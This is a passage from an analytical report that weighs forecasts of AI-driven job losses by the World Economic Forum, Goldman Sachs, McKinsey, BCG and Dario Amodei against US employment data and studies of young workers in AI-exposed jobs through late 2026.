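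Nobody seems to have compared the job totals of any edition with what happened afterwards, so the survey's long history is not yet a reason to trust them. The comparison would be hard because the totals include only changes in certain roles that result from certain trends, and no statistical agency counts jobs that way. Parts of the forecasts are easier to test. Employers surveyed in 2023 expected 26 million fewer jobs in record-keeping and administration by 2027, including cashiers, data-entry clerks and secretaries. The ILO's counts by occupation should eventually give some idea of whether those jobs disappeared, but not of whether AI was the reason.

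### Large employers, stated plans and scaling up

The most obvious criticism concerns which employers are surveyed. Oram (2018), in *The future of work goes beyond the predictions*, objected that the 2018 edition covered only a narrow range of the workforce. Later surveys have still focused on large employers, and the 2025 edition left out small enterprises and the informal sector (work without a formal contract or registration). The World Economic Forum defends its 500-employee threshold by arguing that questions about future roles are most relevant to larger companies, which also account for a significant share of employment. This is reasonable up to a point, since very small businesses are unlikely to plan their staffing five years ahead.

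The omission could bias the total in either direction. All the net job growth in Esposito and Zhang's American data came from new firms. A survey of established companies cannot reach firms that do not exist yet, so it may miss many jobs that AI makes possible. It also misses small businesses that might close because a larger competitor uses AI better.

The survey also records expectations, which may not be consistent with one another. Two supermarket chains may each plan to hire because each expects to take customers from the other. Both will report growth, but at most one will be right. Executives may also prefer to predict retraining rather than redundancies. *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 59 per cent of employers say they plan to redesign jobs and 50 per cent say they plan to move staff from declining roles to growing ones, but employers can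 say this without committing to it.

The World Economic Forum has a practical reason for asking employers about their plans. In *Preparing the future workforce*, it argued that forecasts for 2030, 2040 or 2050 needed a shorter, "operational" horizon beside them, so that leaders could reconsider their current direction and its likely results. The survey could therefore succeed as a planning tool but be wrong as a forecast, if employers read the results and change course.

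The weakest part of the method seems to be scaling up the survey answers to the whole world. The companies surveyed for the 2025 edition employed 14.1 million people, so each of those workers stands for about 84 in the world total. The Forum also applies a single growth rate to each role everywhere, although a supermarket in Germany and one in Nigeria may have very different reasons to keep their cashiers. The problem is worse for large occupations such as farm work, which employs over 200 million people worldwide. A small change in the answers of a few agricultural companies can add or remove millions of jobs in the forecast. The expected gain in farm jobs fell from 35 million in the 2025 edition to 12 million in the 2027 edition. Even allowing for some difference in how the two editions define the role, that fall of 23 million is larger than the total number of jobs that employers now expect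 AI to create.

### Which workers gain and which lose

The direction of change for each occupation is probably more reliable than the totals because it depends less on the scaling. The largest gains in the 2027 edition are in physical work and care, with 12 million more agricultural workers, 10 million more construction workers and 8 million more nurses. Cashiers lose 11 million jobs, and stock-keeping clerks and administrative assistants lose 5 million each. Kitson adds that employers see generative AI as one of the main causes of decline in accounting, data entry and recruitment.

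Most of these gains are therefore in long-established kinds of work, not the new tasks of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, so they are little evidence of whether AI will create such tasks. The survey's totals also do not account for pay. Twelve million new farm jobs would more than offset the loss of 11 million cashiers' jobs in the count, even if the farm jobs were on another continent and paid less.

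The 2027 edition is the first to map how workers could move out of declining roles. The Forum found that 44 per cent of the roles most similar to a declining role are themselves declining, and that about six in ten routes into a growing role require changing job family. More than half of growing roles combine three or more broad groups of skills, compared with 14 per cent of declining roles.

Cashiers are in the worst position because, according to Gibson, the survey covers no similar role that employers expect to grow. Web developers also face a decline of 22 per cent, and software testers one of 16 per cent. But their skills are close to those of full-stack engineers, who build both the visible and the underlying parts of software and whose numbers are growing fast. Losing a job to AI is likely to harm a web developer less than a cashier, who probably earned less to begin with.

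Training could help, but employers do not plan to offer it to everyone who needs it. They expect 64 of every 100 workers to need training by 2032. They would train 31 in their current roles and move 19 to other roles, while the remaining 14 are unlikely to get the training they need. In the 2025 edition, 59 needed training and 11 were unlikely to get it. Sriram Gutta, who heads the Forum's work on the economy and society, told Gibson's readers that "many people in declining roles have the fewest options".

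Cost may be one reason for the gap. More than half of employers expect to wait at least six months for a return on training, and they have little reason to pay for a cashier to train as a nurse and work for another employer. The 14 workers would have to pay for their own training or rely on the state, which is easier for people with savings and people in rich countries.

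## Goldman Sachs's estimates of displaced workers

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimate how much work AI could do, then use the effects of earlier technologies to judge how many people will lose their jobs. They do not ask employers about their plans. In March 2023 they estimated that AI could automate work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. In August 2025 they expected it to displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers. By October 2026 they had raised this to as much as 9 per cent, and they expected slower hiring to reduce employment by a further 3 per cent. The increase comes mostly from a change in what Goldman counts rather than from growing pessimism about AI.

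### From exposed tasks to 300 million jobs

The first estimate appeared in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues used an American database that breaks more than 900 occupations down into activities. They judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of activity, such as processing information and scheduling work, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Completing tax forms for a small business is at level 4, while studying international tax law is at level 6. They weighted each occupation's tasks by importance and complexity to find the share that AI could do, and assumed that AI could not automate largely physical or outdoor jobs.

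By this method, AI could do 25 per cent of all American work, with shares of 46 per cent within office administration and 6 per cent within construction. The 300 million figure comes from the worldwide share, which was 18 per cent. It is a total of tasks rather than people, so if AI can do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, the total rises by one job even if all four people stay employed.

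Hatzius and colleagues assumed "for illustration" that AI would replace any job in which it could do at least half of the work. Under that assumption, it would replace 7 per cent of American employment. AI could do between 25 and 50 per cent of the work in most of the exposed occupations, so a lower threshold could have produced a much larger estimate.

Three years later, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) still put exposure to automation at 25 per cent of American work hours and 300 million jobs worldwide, although AI had become far more capable. The method may partly explain this, since exposure rose only to 27 per cent when Hatzius and colleagues raised the ceiling on task difficulty from level 4 to level 6. Adding physical work, on the assumption that AI would be combined with robots, raised it to 35 per cent.

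### From productivity to displaced workers

Goldman's later estimates assume that output per worker will be about 15 per cent higher once companies have fully adopted AI, and draw on the job losses that occurred when earlier technologies raised productivity. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) gave a baseline of 6 to 7 per cent of workers displaced, with a range of 3 to 14 per cent under other assumptions. It also estimated that only 2.5 per cent of American employment would be at risk if the uses of AI at that time spread across the economy. More than half of the baseline displacement therefore depended on uses that companies had yet to develop.

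In June 2026 Goldman changed how it estimates displacement. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) explains that the earlier estimate was based on the number of unemployed workers, while the new one is based on the flow of workers out of their jobs. If AI displaces 100 workers and 40 of them soon find other jobs, unemployment rises by only 60.

The Chinese financial journalist 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！* (2026), sets out the arithmetic. In the historical data, each 1 per cent of productivity that came from new technology raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at its peak, and the effect faded after about two years. The same 1 per cent raised total job losses by 0.5 to 0.6 points and reduced hiring by about 0.2 points. Goldman got similar results from data on the whole economy and on separate industries. With a 15 per cent gain, the sums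 are:

- displaced workers: 15 × 0.6 = 9 per cent
- slower hiring: 15 × 0.2 = 3 per cent

The lower figure of 0.5 would give 7.5 per cent, which is why Goldman writes "up to" 9. The two results do not add up to 12 per cent of workers losing their jobs, because slower hiring does not put anyone out of a job. It mostly hurts people looking for work, including those who have just left school or university.

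The estimate of displaced workers depends most on the assumed productivity gain. In the 2023 report, Hatzius and colleagues considered gains from 0.3 to about 3 percentage points a year for ten years, depending on how capable AI became and how widely companies used it. If each 1 per cent gain displaces 0.6 per cent of workers, that range would displace about 2 to 18 per cent of workers. Nobody has yet observed the assumed 15 per cent gain. It also seems to come from the 2023 calculation, which arrived at about 1.5 points a year partly by assuming that AI would displace 7 per cent of workers. This makes the estimate only mildly circular, because the gain was still 1.2 points a year with no displacement.

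The 0.6 is also uncertain, because it is based on technologies that mostly took over parts of jobs. If AI can do whole jobs, it might displace more people for the same gain in productivity.

### How 15 million displaced workers could find other jobs

Nine per cent is about 15 million American workers. Joseph Briggs, the Goldman economist behind the estimate, expects them to move to other jobs, although PYMNTS reported the estimate under a headline about AI eliminating 15 million jobs. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, 1.5 million people are displaced each year. If each takes six months to find work, about 750,000 of them are unemployed at any one time, a little under half a per cent of the labour force.

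The speed of AI adoption therefore matters more for unemployment than for the total number of workers displaced. *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse* (2026), from the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports scenarios from a January 2026 Goldman note. In the central case, unemployment rises by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. It rises by 1.2 points if companies adopt AI faster or if AI displaces more workers than past technologies did, and by 2.4 points, or roughly four million people, in a downside case that combines the two.

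The time it takes to find a new job matters just as much. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over are suffering most and that job searches are taking about five weeks longer. Adding five weeks to a six-month search would raise the number of people unemployed at any one time by about a fifth.

Briggs explained the case for re-employment on Goldman Sachs's *Exchanges* podcast in June 2026. The American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, so creating jobs 5 per cent faster would absorb another 1.5 million people a year. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that job creation will speed up. Briggs relies on history to argue that it will, in particular the claim that technology created 85 per cent of job growth since 1940. Goldman derived that figure from Autor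 and colleagues' estimate of new work since 1940, which is probably too high and includes some jobs that needed no new technology.

On the same podcast, the economist Daron Acemoglu said that "no general law of economics" makes job creation match job destruction. He expected net job losses of less than 2 to 4 per cent within five years, and larger ones over 10 to 15 years if companies kept investing mainly in replacing workers. His forecast is arguably more pessimistic than Goldman's, despite the lower figure, because Goldman's 9 per cent is a gross figure and Briggs expects new jobs to offset those losses in the long run.

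### The claim that job losses wait for a recession

Briggs's October 2026 note also argues that automation displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. Lichtenberg (2026) describes this argument in detail in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Two of Briggs's colleagues had made the same argument a year earlier, citing the explanation that companies use recessions to restructure and to lay off people in less productive areas. Reorganising an office also disrupts its work, which does less harm when customers are scarce.

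The main evidence is the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators. It held steady during expansions, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never fully recovered. Briggs found a similar pattern across industries. When unemployment was already rising nationally, each 1 per cent gain in productivity from new technology raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more than the usual 0.3 to 0.4.

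Briggs also studied 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, including proofreaders, meter readers, travel agents and bank tellers. These occupations lost an average of 25 per cent of their jobs in five years, and photo processors lost nearly 60 per cent. For each percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 per cent. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would cut their employment by about another 12 per cent. Goldman chose these occupations because technology had disrupted them severely, so it treats the 25 per cent average as close to an upper limit for the jobs most exposed to AI.

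The evidence is suggestive, but recessions reduce employment in most occupations even without automation. If a one-point rise in unemployment reduces employment in a typical occupation by about 1 per cent, only about 3 points of the 4 per cent fall are specific to the disrupted occupations. Many routine jobs are also in manufacturing, which tends to lose many jobs in recessions. These jobs did not come back, which is better evidence for Briggs because employment normally recovers after a recession. But competition from imports could also have kept factory jobs from returning. Four recessions are also very few to generalise from, and the last began with a pandemic.

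Whether the claim is right matters because someone who loses a job in a recession has to compete with everyone else who has just lost one, and may have to live on savings for longer.

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman, in its outlook for 2027, acknowledged that the wave of AI layoffs many people feared for 2026 had not come. The bank forecast no recession in 2027 and expected displacement to grow in later years. There is a risk that Goldman could explain every year with few layoffs as a delay, when AI may be replacing fewer people than the bank thinks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a "normal technology", compares work to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks as AI does more of the core task, and the bun grows as people spend more time checking and supervising.

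A recession would help to decide between these views. Briggs's claim would fail if unemployment rose by two or three points and the occupations most exposed to AI shrank no more than others that had behaved similarly in past recessions. It would also look weak if those jobs disappeared but returned with the recovery. Heavy AI layoffs during an expansion would refute the claim about timing but not the 9 per cent estimate. That estimate can be tested without a recession, because job losses should rise by about half a point within two years of each 1 per cent that AI adds to productivity. If AI raised productivity by 5 per cent and job losses barely moved, Goldman's multiplier would be wrong. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026. One weak month is not a recession, but the recession test may come sooner than Goldman expects.

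### Layoffs and data-centre construction

Goldman also tracks AI's effect on jobs so far. In December 2026 Briggs and a colleague, Sarah Dong, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, warns that the two figures are not comparable, so the difference of 111,000 should not be read as the net number of jobs AI has created.

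The 208,000 figure includes only layoffs that companies announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, since AI is a more flattering explanation than weak sales. The 319,000 figure for construction is an estimate of how far employment has risen above a trend, so it depends on how Goldman calculates that trend. It compares the level of employment at two dates, whereas the layoff figure is a running total over three and a half years, and many of the people laid off will have found other work in that time.

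The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, that the boom will create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only about 697,000 permanent ones. Even while they last, the construction jobs are of little use to a laid-off graphic designer with no training as an electrician.

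Goldman Sachs tries to include jobs that nobody announced in its model of AI's net effect on employment. In February 2026, investingLive (2026) reported that the bank's base case was a loss of roughly 20,000 jobs a month during 2026 in industries exposed to AI. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) later estimated a net loss of 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. For that estimate, the economist Elsie Peng separated occupations where AI mainly replaces people, such as insurance claims clerks, from those where it mainly assists them, such as construction managers. AI added about 9,000 jobs a month in the occupations it mainly assists, which implies a loss of about 25,000 a month in those where it mainly replaces people.

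By June the estimate had fallen to about 11,000 jobs a month. Lichtenberg attributes the improvement to data-centre construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month, so the 11,000 seems to account for those jobs already. In October, Goldman put the shortfall in the most exposed industries at about 10,000 and treated construction as a separate gain that largely offset it. AI's net effect could therefore be a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month, or almost nothing if the construction jobs have yet to be counted. Both figures are small compared with the country's total of more than 150 million jobs.

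Goldman's forecast of 15 million displaced workers in ten years would mean an average of 125,000 a month, but the layoffs that companies attribute to AI have averaged about 5,000 a month since May 2023. They peaked in the spring of 2026 and fell to about 1,200 in October. This does not refute the forecast, because only 25 per cent of American workplaces used AI by December 2026, and the ten-year period in the 2023 report starts when about half of businesses have adopted it. In August 2025 Goldman found no significant link between exposure to AI and job growth or unemployment across industries. By December 2026 it found that industries outside manufacturing that used AI more had weaker job growth and higher unemployment, and that the link was statistically significant. Many of those industries are in technology, where companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so AI may not be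 the only cause.

### The McKinsey and BCG forecasts

The research arm of the consultancy McKinsey projects that 6 million to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035. The midpoint is 11 million, about 7 per cent of employees. This is close to Goldman's figure, but Goldman also counts people who lose a job and find another in the same occupation, such as a bookkeeper who is hired elsewhere as a bookkeeper. McKinsey's estimate and Goldman's 15 million could therefore both be right.

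Boston Consulting Group (BCG), another consultancy, forecasts greater job losses, and sooner. In *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI could eliminate 10 to 15 per cent of American jobs, or roughly 16 to 25 million, in about five years or perhaps longer. Like Goldman, they begin with the share of each job's tasks that AI could do. They set aside jobs where that share is below 40 per cent, which leaves 43 per cent of jobs. For each of these, they judge whether AI will replace people or assist them, and whether customers would buy much more if the product became cheaper. They base their judgement of demand on how sales in each industry have responded to prices and how many vacancies employers struggle to fill.

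In about 12 per cent of American jobs, including call-centre work, AI replaces people and demand cannot grow much. BCG estimates job losses in this group by multiplying the number of jobs by the share of tasks AI can do. In another 12 per cent, including insurance sales, AI replaces people but demand can grow, so BCG reduces the estimated loss by up to half. If AI could do 60 per cent of the tasks in both groups, the total loss would be between 11 and 14 per cent of American jobs, which is close to BCG's range.

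BCG improves on converting exposure directly into job losses by taking account of demand, but it limits how much difference demand can make. For the company with fifty workers answering enquiries, where AI takes over 60 per cent of the work, BCG's formula gives thirty vulnerable jobs if demand is fixed and at least fifteen if it can grow. The formula never gives an increase in employment, although on Bessen's arithmetic employment would rise to 79 if the elasticity of demand were 1.5.

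BCG is probably too optimistic about jobs where AI assists people but demand is limited, such as content marketing. These jobs make up 14 per cent of the total, and BCG expects employment in them to hold steady as people move to harder work. But if each marketer produces a third more and the company wants no more marketing, it needs a quarter fewer marketers. Peng also notes that AI can reduce the number of workers a company needs even when it only assists them.

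Emerson and colleagues stress that their estimate is not a forecast of unemployment. It leaves out new jobs, recessions and any improvement in AI beyond current systems. They count software engineers among the workers AI assists, because people still design systems and check the results. They acknowledge that better models could change this.

All of these forecasters have a commercial interest in AI. Goldman trades, or may trade, in the securities of companies its reports discuss, and it pays its analysts partly according to the bank's profits, although its analysts certified in the 2023 report that business considerations had not influenced their views. McKinsey and BCG sell advice to companies that are reorganising. BCG's article warns chief executives against both cutting too many staff and changing too little, and either worry is a reason to hire a consultant. It is hard to tell whether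 these interests would raise or lower their estimates, because a large estimate of job losses attracts attention, while a forecast of strong productivity growth and brief unemployment reassures investors. BCG at least publishes its formula, so readers can change the assumptions and see how they affect its estimate of 10 to 15 per cent.

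## Dario Amodei's entry-level jobs forecast and the employment data

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of mass job losses in May 2025. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

The five years end in May 2030. The American labour force is about 171 million people, so unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent would mean about 17 to 34 million people out of work and looking for a job. In November 2026, a year and a half after the interview, 6.9 million people were unemployed, or 4.0 per cent of the labour force.

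### Amodei's reasoning

The World Economic Forum and Goldman Sachs explain how they reach their figures, but Amodei gave no calculation. He based his forecast on AI models' continuing improvement at more and more tasks. In 2025 people used them mainly for help with their jobs, and he expected companies to move towards having AI do the job itself, perhaps within two years. Axios reports that he and others feared executives would see the savings and stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the staff who remain. Junior staff are especially vulnerable because they often do the routine work. Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn gave the example of young lawyers who learned their trade by reviewing documents.

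The weakest step is the last, where Axios expected companies to switch to AI almost overnight once it could match people. Many managers have reasons other than output to keep staff. The political writer Richard Hanania listed eight of them in November 2026, as Lichtenberg reports, including having someone to share the blame and not wanting to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs. Competition should eventually push companies to stop keeping staff for such reasons, though probably not overnight.

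The two parts of the forecast are also hard to reconcile. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of about 32 million white-collar jobs by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American groups that study work. If a quarter of these are entry-level, losing half of that quarter would remove 4 million jobs and raise unemployment by a little over two percentage points, even if nobody found other work. A broader definition of white-collar work would give a larger number. But 10 per cent unemployment requires 10 million more people out of work, so it would probably also take heavy job losses among experienced staff.

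### Later remarks and Anthropic's interest

Amodei's position has since moved back and forth, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid workers. In May he sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the other 10 per cent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. In June he said that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

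Whether the May remark is a retreat from the original forecast, as it sounds, depends on demand. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. By Bessen's formula, an elasticity of 1 would be enough, provided the AI is free and the price falls by the full 90 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales would roughly triple and about two-thirds of the jobs would disappear.

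Anthropic sells the kind of AI that Amodei was describing, and a warning that a product can replace staff also advertises it. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting the company's models. Critics accuse him of hype, and he replies that they should ask what happens if he is right. He also suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and pointed out that this was against his economic interest. His financial stake is a reason to check the forecast against outside evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

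Some of the evidence against Amodei's forecast comes from his own company. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market. Official data showed that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Anthropic's model Claude, relative to workers whose jobs contain few such tasks. McCrory also found that there was no occupation in the government's database for which Claude handled every task, and that people with more expertise got better results from it. But hiring of young workers had weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI.

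### The official figures to December 2026

The United States measures its job market in several ways, and most of the latest figures look healthy.

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% (November) | lowest since January 2025 |
| Change in payroll jobs | −6,000 (November) | forecast of +90,000 |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | 181,000 (week to 28 November) | lowest since May 1969 |
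| Layoffs and dismissals, as a share of jobs | 1.0% (October) | near historic lows |
| Hires, as a share of jobs | 3.4% (October) | same as September |
| Voluntary departures, as a share of jobs | 2.1% (October) | slightly lower than September |
| Job openings rate | 4.6% (October) | highest since May 2024 |

The figure for benefit claims is remarkable because the labour force in 1969 was less than half its present size. Thomas Simons, an economist at the investment bank Jefferies, cautioned that the Thanksgiving holiday may have distorted it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969* (2026). The steadier four-week average was 194,000, after mostly moving between 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022, according to Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026).

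November's fall of 6,000 jobs surprised forecasters, but it is far too small to mean much. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) took it as a sign that employers might be cutting back on hiring because of high interest rates and inflation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), however, a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. Revisions can also be larger than the November fall. The bureau first reported a gain of 29,000 jobs for September and raised it to 60,000 a month later. In December it cut the figure to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

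Payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month from September to November. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argues that this pace, which would once have been alarming, is now enough to lower unemployment slightly because so few people are joining the labour force. The labour force grew by about 337,000 in the past year, compared with more than a million the year before. Slow job growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is destroying jobs. Low unemployment is also a little less reassuring, since employers have fewer newcomers to absorb.

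The most direct count of AI job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks the reasons employers give when they announce cuts. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total. By October the number fell to 1,265, the lowest of the year. Even the May record is small compared with the 1.6 million people American employers laid off or dismissed in September.

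Like Goldman's tally of AI layoffs, Challenger's count depends on what employers choose to say. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a critical review by a campaign group, argues that many companies blamed AI for layoffs that corrected excessive hiring during the pandemic. Employers might also have become more reluctant to mention AI after May, so the fall to 1,265 doesn't prove that AI replaced fewer people in the autumn.

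*The Economist* made the case for an AI jobs boom in September 2026, and some official figures fit it. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. Employment in professional and business services had grown by 269,000 since October 2025. However, openings are only advertised vacancies, and the hiring rate did not change.

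### How slow hiring can hide displacement

A company can use AI to shrink its staff without laying anyone off. Nationally, 2.1 per cent of workers quit their jobs each month. A company with 1,000 staff that lost people at this rate and replaced none of them would have about 775 left after a year. Because it would have announced no cuts and laid no one off, the reduction would not appear in Challenger's count or the official layoff rate.

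The people the employer would otherwise have hired are also hard to identify in the statistics. A graduate who keeps looking for work counts as unemployed, but without a recent job usually doesn't qualify for unemployment benefits and so doesn't appear in the claims data. A graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed. Someone who goes back to university or gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed. In October, 6.0 million Americans outside the labour force said they wanted a job.

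To estimate how many white-collar jobs companies never created, Burning Glass and RAISE US projected the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present. If that trend had continued, the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

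The shortfall depends partly on the trend the researchers chose, and white-collar work might not have kept growing at its old pace. The actual fall of 700,000 is harder to dismiss, because a general shortage of workers would not explain why other jobs grew. But the fall began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when AI could do far less than it can now. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap.

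Slow hiring can also reinforce itself. When few people leave their jobs, few posts open up for newcomers, and workers who see little hiring are less willing to leave. This would hurt young people most even without AI.

AI can also slow hiring without doing anybody's work. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, suggests that uncertainty about AI may make employers hesitate, and that spending may be moving from industries that need many workers to those that need a lot of equipment. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said similarly in April that even where AI is not replacing a job, it is taking the money for it. Companies worldwide are investing more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026. If a bank puts off hiring analysts so it can pay for computing, it has fewer jobs because of AI, but those jobs could return if the spending slows, even if AI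 keeps improving.

### Studies of young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence for Amodei's forecast comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each age group from late 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

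Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. A November 2025 revision of the paper put the fall at 16 per cent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 per cent below its 2022 peak. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where people mostly use it for assistance. Pay changed much less than employment.

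A technology company that had hired too many people in 2021 might cut its young developers for that reason alone, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared exposed and less exposed workers within the same company. The fall remained, and it also remained when they excluded technology companies. The comparison within companies rules out any shock that hit all of a company's young workers equally, but not one that hit junior office staff harder than, for example, junior warehouse staff. Higher interest rates might have this effect if managers treat trainee analysts as a long-term investment.

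TechEquity criticises studies of this kind for relying on measures of exposure, which often come from an AI model's judgement of what AI can do. Of the 28 widely cited studies it reviewed, 13 concluded that AI was causing or would cause significant displacement, 13 were inconclusive and 2 predicted that new jobs would offset any losses. More than half of the first 13 used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could perform. The criticism is fair for studies that calculate job losses directly from exposure, but it matters less for the Stanford study, which used exposure only to sort occupations and took its employment figures from payrolls.

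Evidence from Denmark is harder for the Stanford researchers to explain. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces on whether they used AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and customer support. The average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the study could rule out any larger than 2 per cent. It also found that employment of young Danes in exposed jobs had fallen, much as it had in America, but the fall was unrelated to whether employers used AI.

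If AI had caused the Danish fall, the fall should have been larger at companies that used AI. Something else therefore seems to have reduced hiring of young people in these jobs in Denmark, and the same may be true in the United States. The argument isn't conclusive, because a company that doesn't use AI might still stop hiring juniors in anticipation of it, or buy services from a supplier that uses it. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do a day of a programmer's work.

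The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studies the whole American economy. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found no clear link between changes in the mix of occupations and AI's arrival.

The Yale and Stanford results can both be right. If two million Americans aged 22 to 25 would normally work in the most exposed jobs, a 13 per cent fall would remove 260,000 jobs. That is about 0.15 per cent of the labour force, too little to stand out in national figures. Berger similarly calls broad employment counts poor barometers of AI's effect. This is also a reason for caution about Goldman's December finding that industries using more AI had weaker job growth.

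### Junior and senior, low-paid and high-paid

The clearest divide so far is by experience. In the industries that use AI most, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. Unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers as a whole, but Berger notes that software developers' share of all American employment rose over the year to October 2026. Autor and Thompson expected roughly this combination, arguing that AI coding tools would help senior engineers and hurt juniors. Berger thinks AI is probably one cause of higher unemployment among young graduates, but not the only one.

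Official figures can easily miss this because the bureau's main unemployment rates by education start at age 25, which leaves out most new graduates. In October, the rate was only 2.6 per cent for Americans with a degree, compared with 3.8 per cent for those who finished high school and did not go to college.

A shortage of junior posts could eventually lead to a shortage of senior staff. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, estimated in November 2026 that about ten people with AI could now do much of its analysis. He was not proposing cuts. The economist Claudia Sahm asked where senior leaders would come from if the junior roles disappeared. No single employer has much reason to solve this problem, since a company that trains beginners may lose them to one that doesn't.

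The divide by pay is much less clear. Goldman sees weaker employment in customer service, which usually pays poorly, but also in marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. The Stanford researchers found that employment fell among young customer service workers and young software developers, but grew among young health aides, who earn little. White-collar employment has fallen since 2023 while other employment has risen, so on the whole the better-paid side of the economy has done worse. But degree holders are still less likely to be unemployed than people without degrees. People whose parents can pay their rent can also get through a slow start to a well-paid career more easily.

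### What can already be judged

The one-year version of Amodei's forecast has failed. In May 2026, a year after the interview, American unemployment was between 4.1 and 4.3 per cent, and it has fallen since. The five-year version is still open, but unemployment would have to rise by about 240,000 people every month from now on to reach 10 per cent by May 2030. Such a rise can't be ruled out, partly because Goldman argues that job losses from automation happen mostly in recessions, and partly because AI keeps improving quickly.

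The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to test, because Amodei did not define them and no agency counts them. A fall of 13 or 16 per cent would be roughly a quarter to a third of the 50 per cent loss he forecast. But the Stanford figure is relative to less exposed jobs, covers only the most exposed occupations, and may include losses that AI did not cause. Job advertisements for beginners have fallen by less and have not collapsed.

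Amodei was more convincing about who AI would affect first. Hiring has weakened while layoffs have stayed rare, and young people in jobs exposed to AI have done worse than their older colleagues. But high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could produce the same pattern, so it is weaker evidence for his forecast than it seems.

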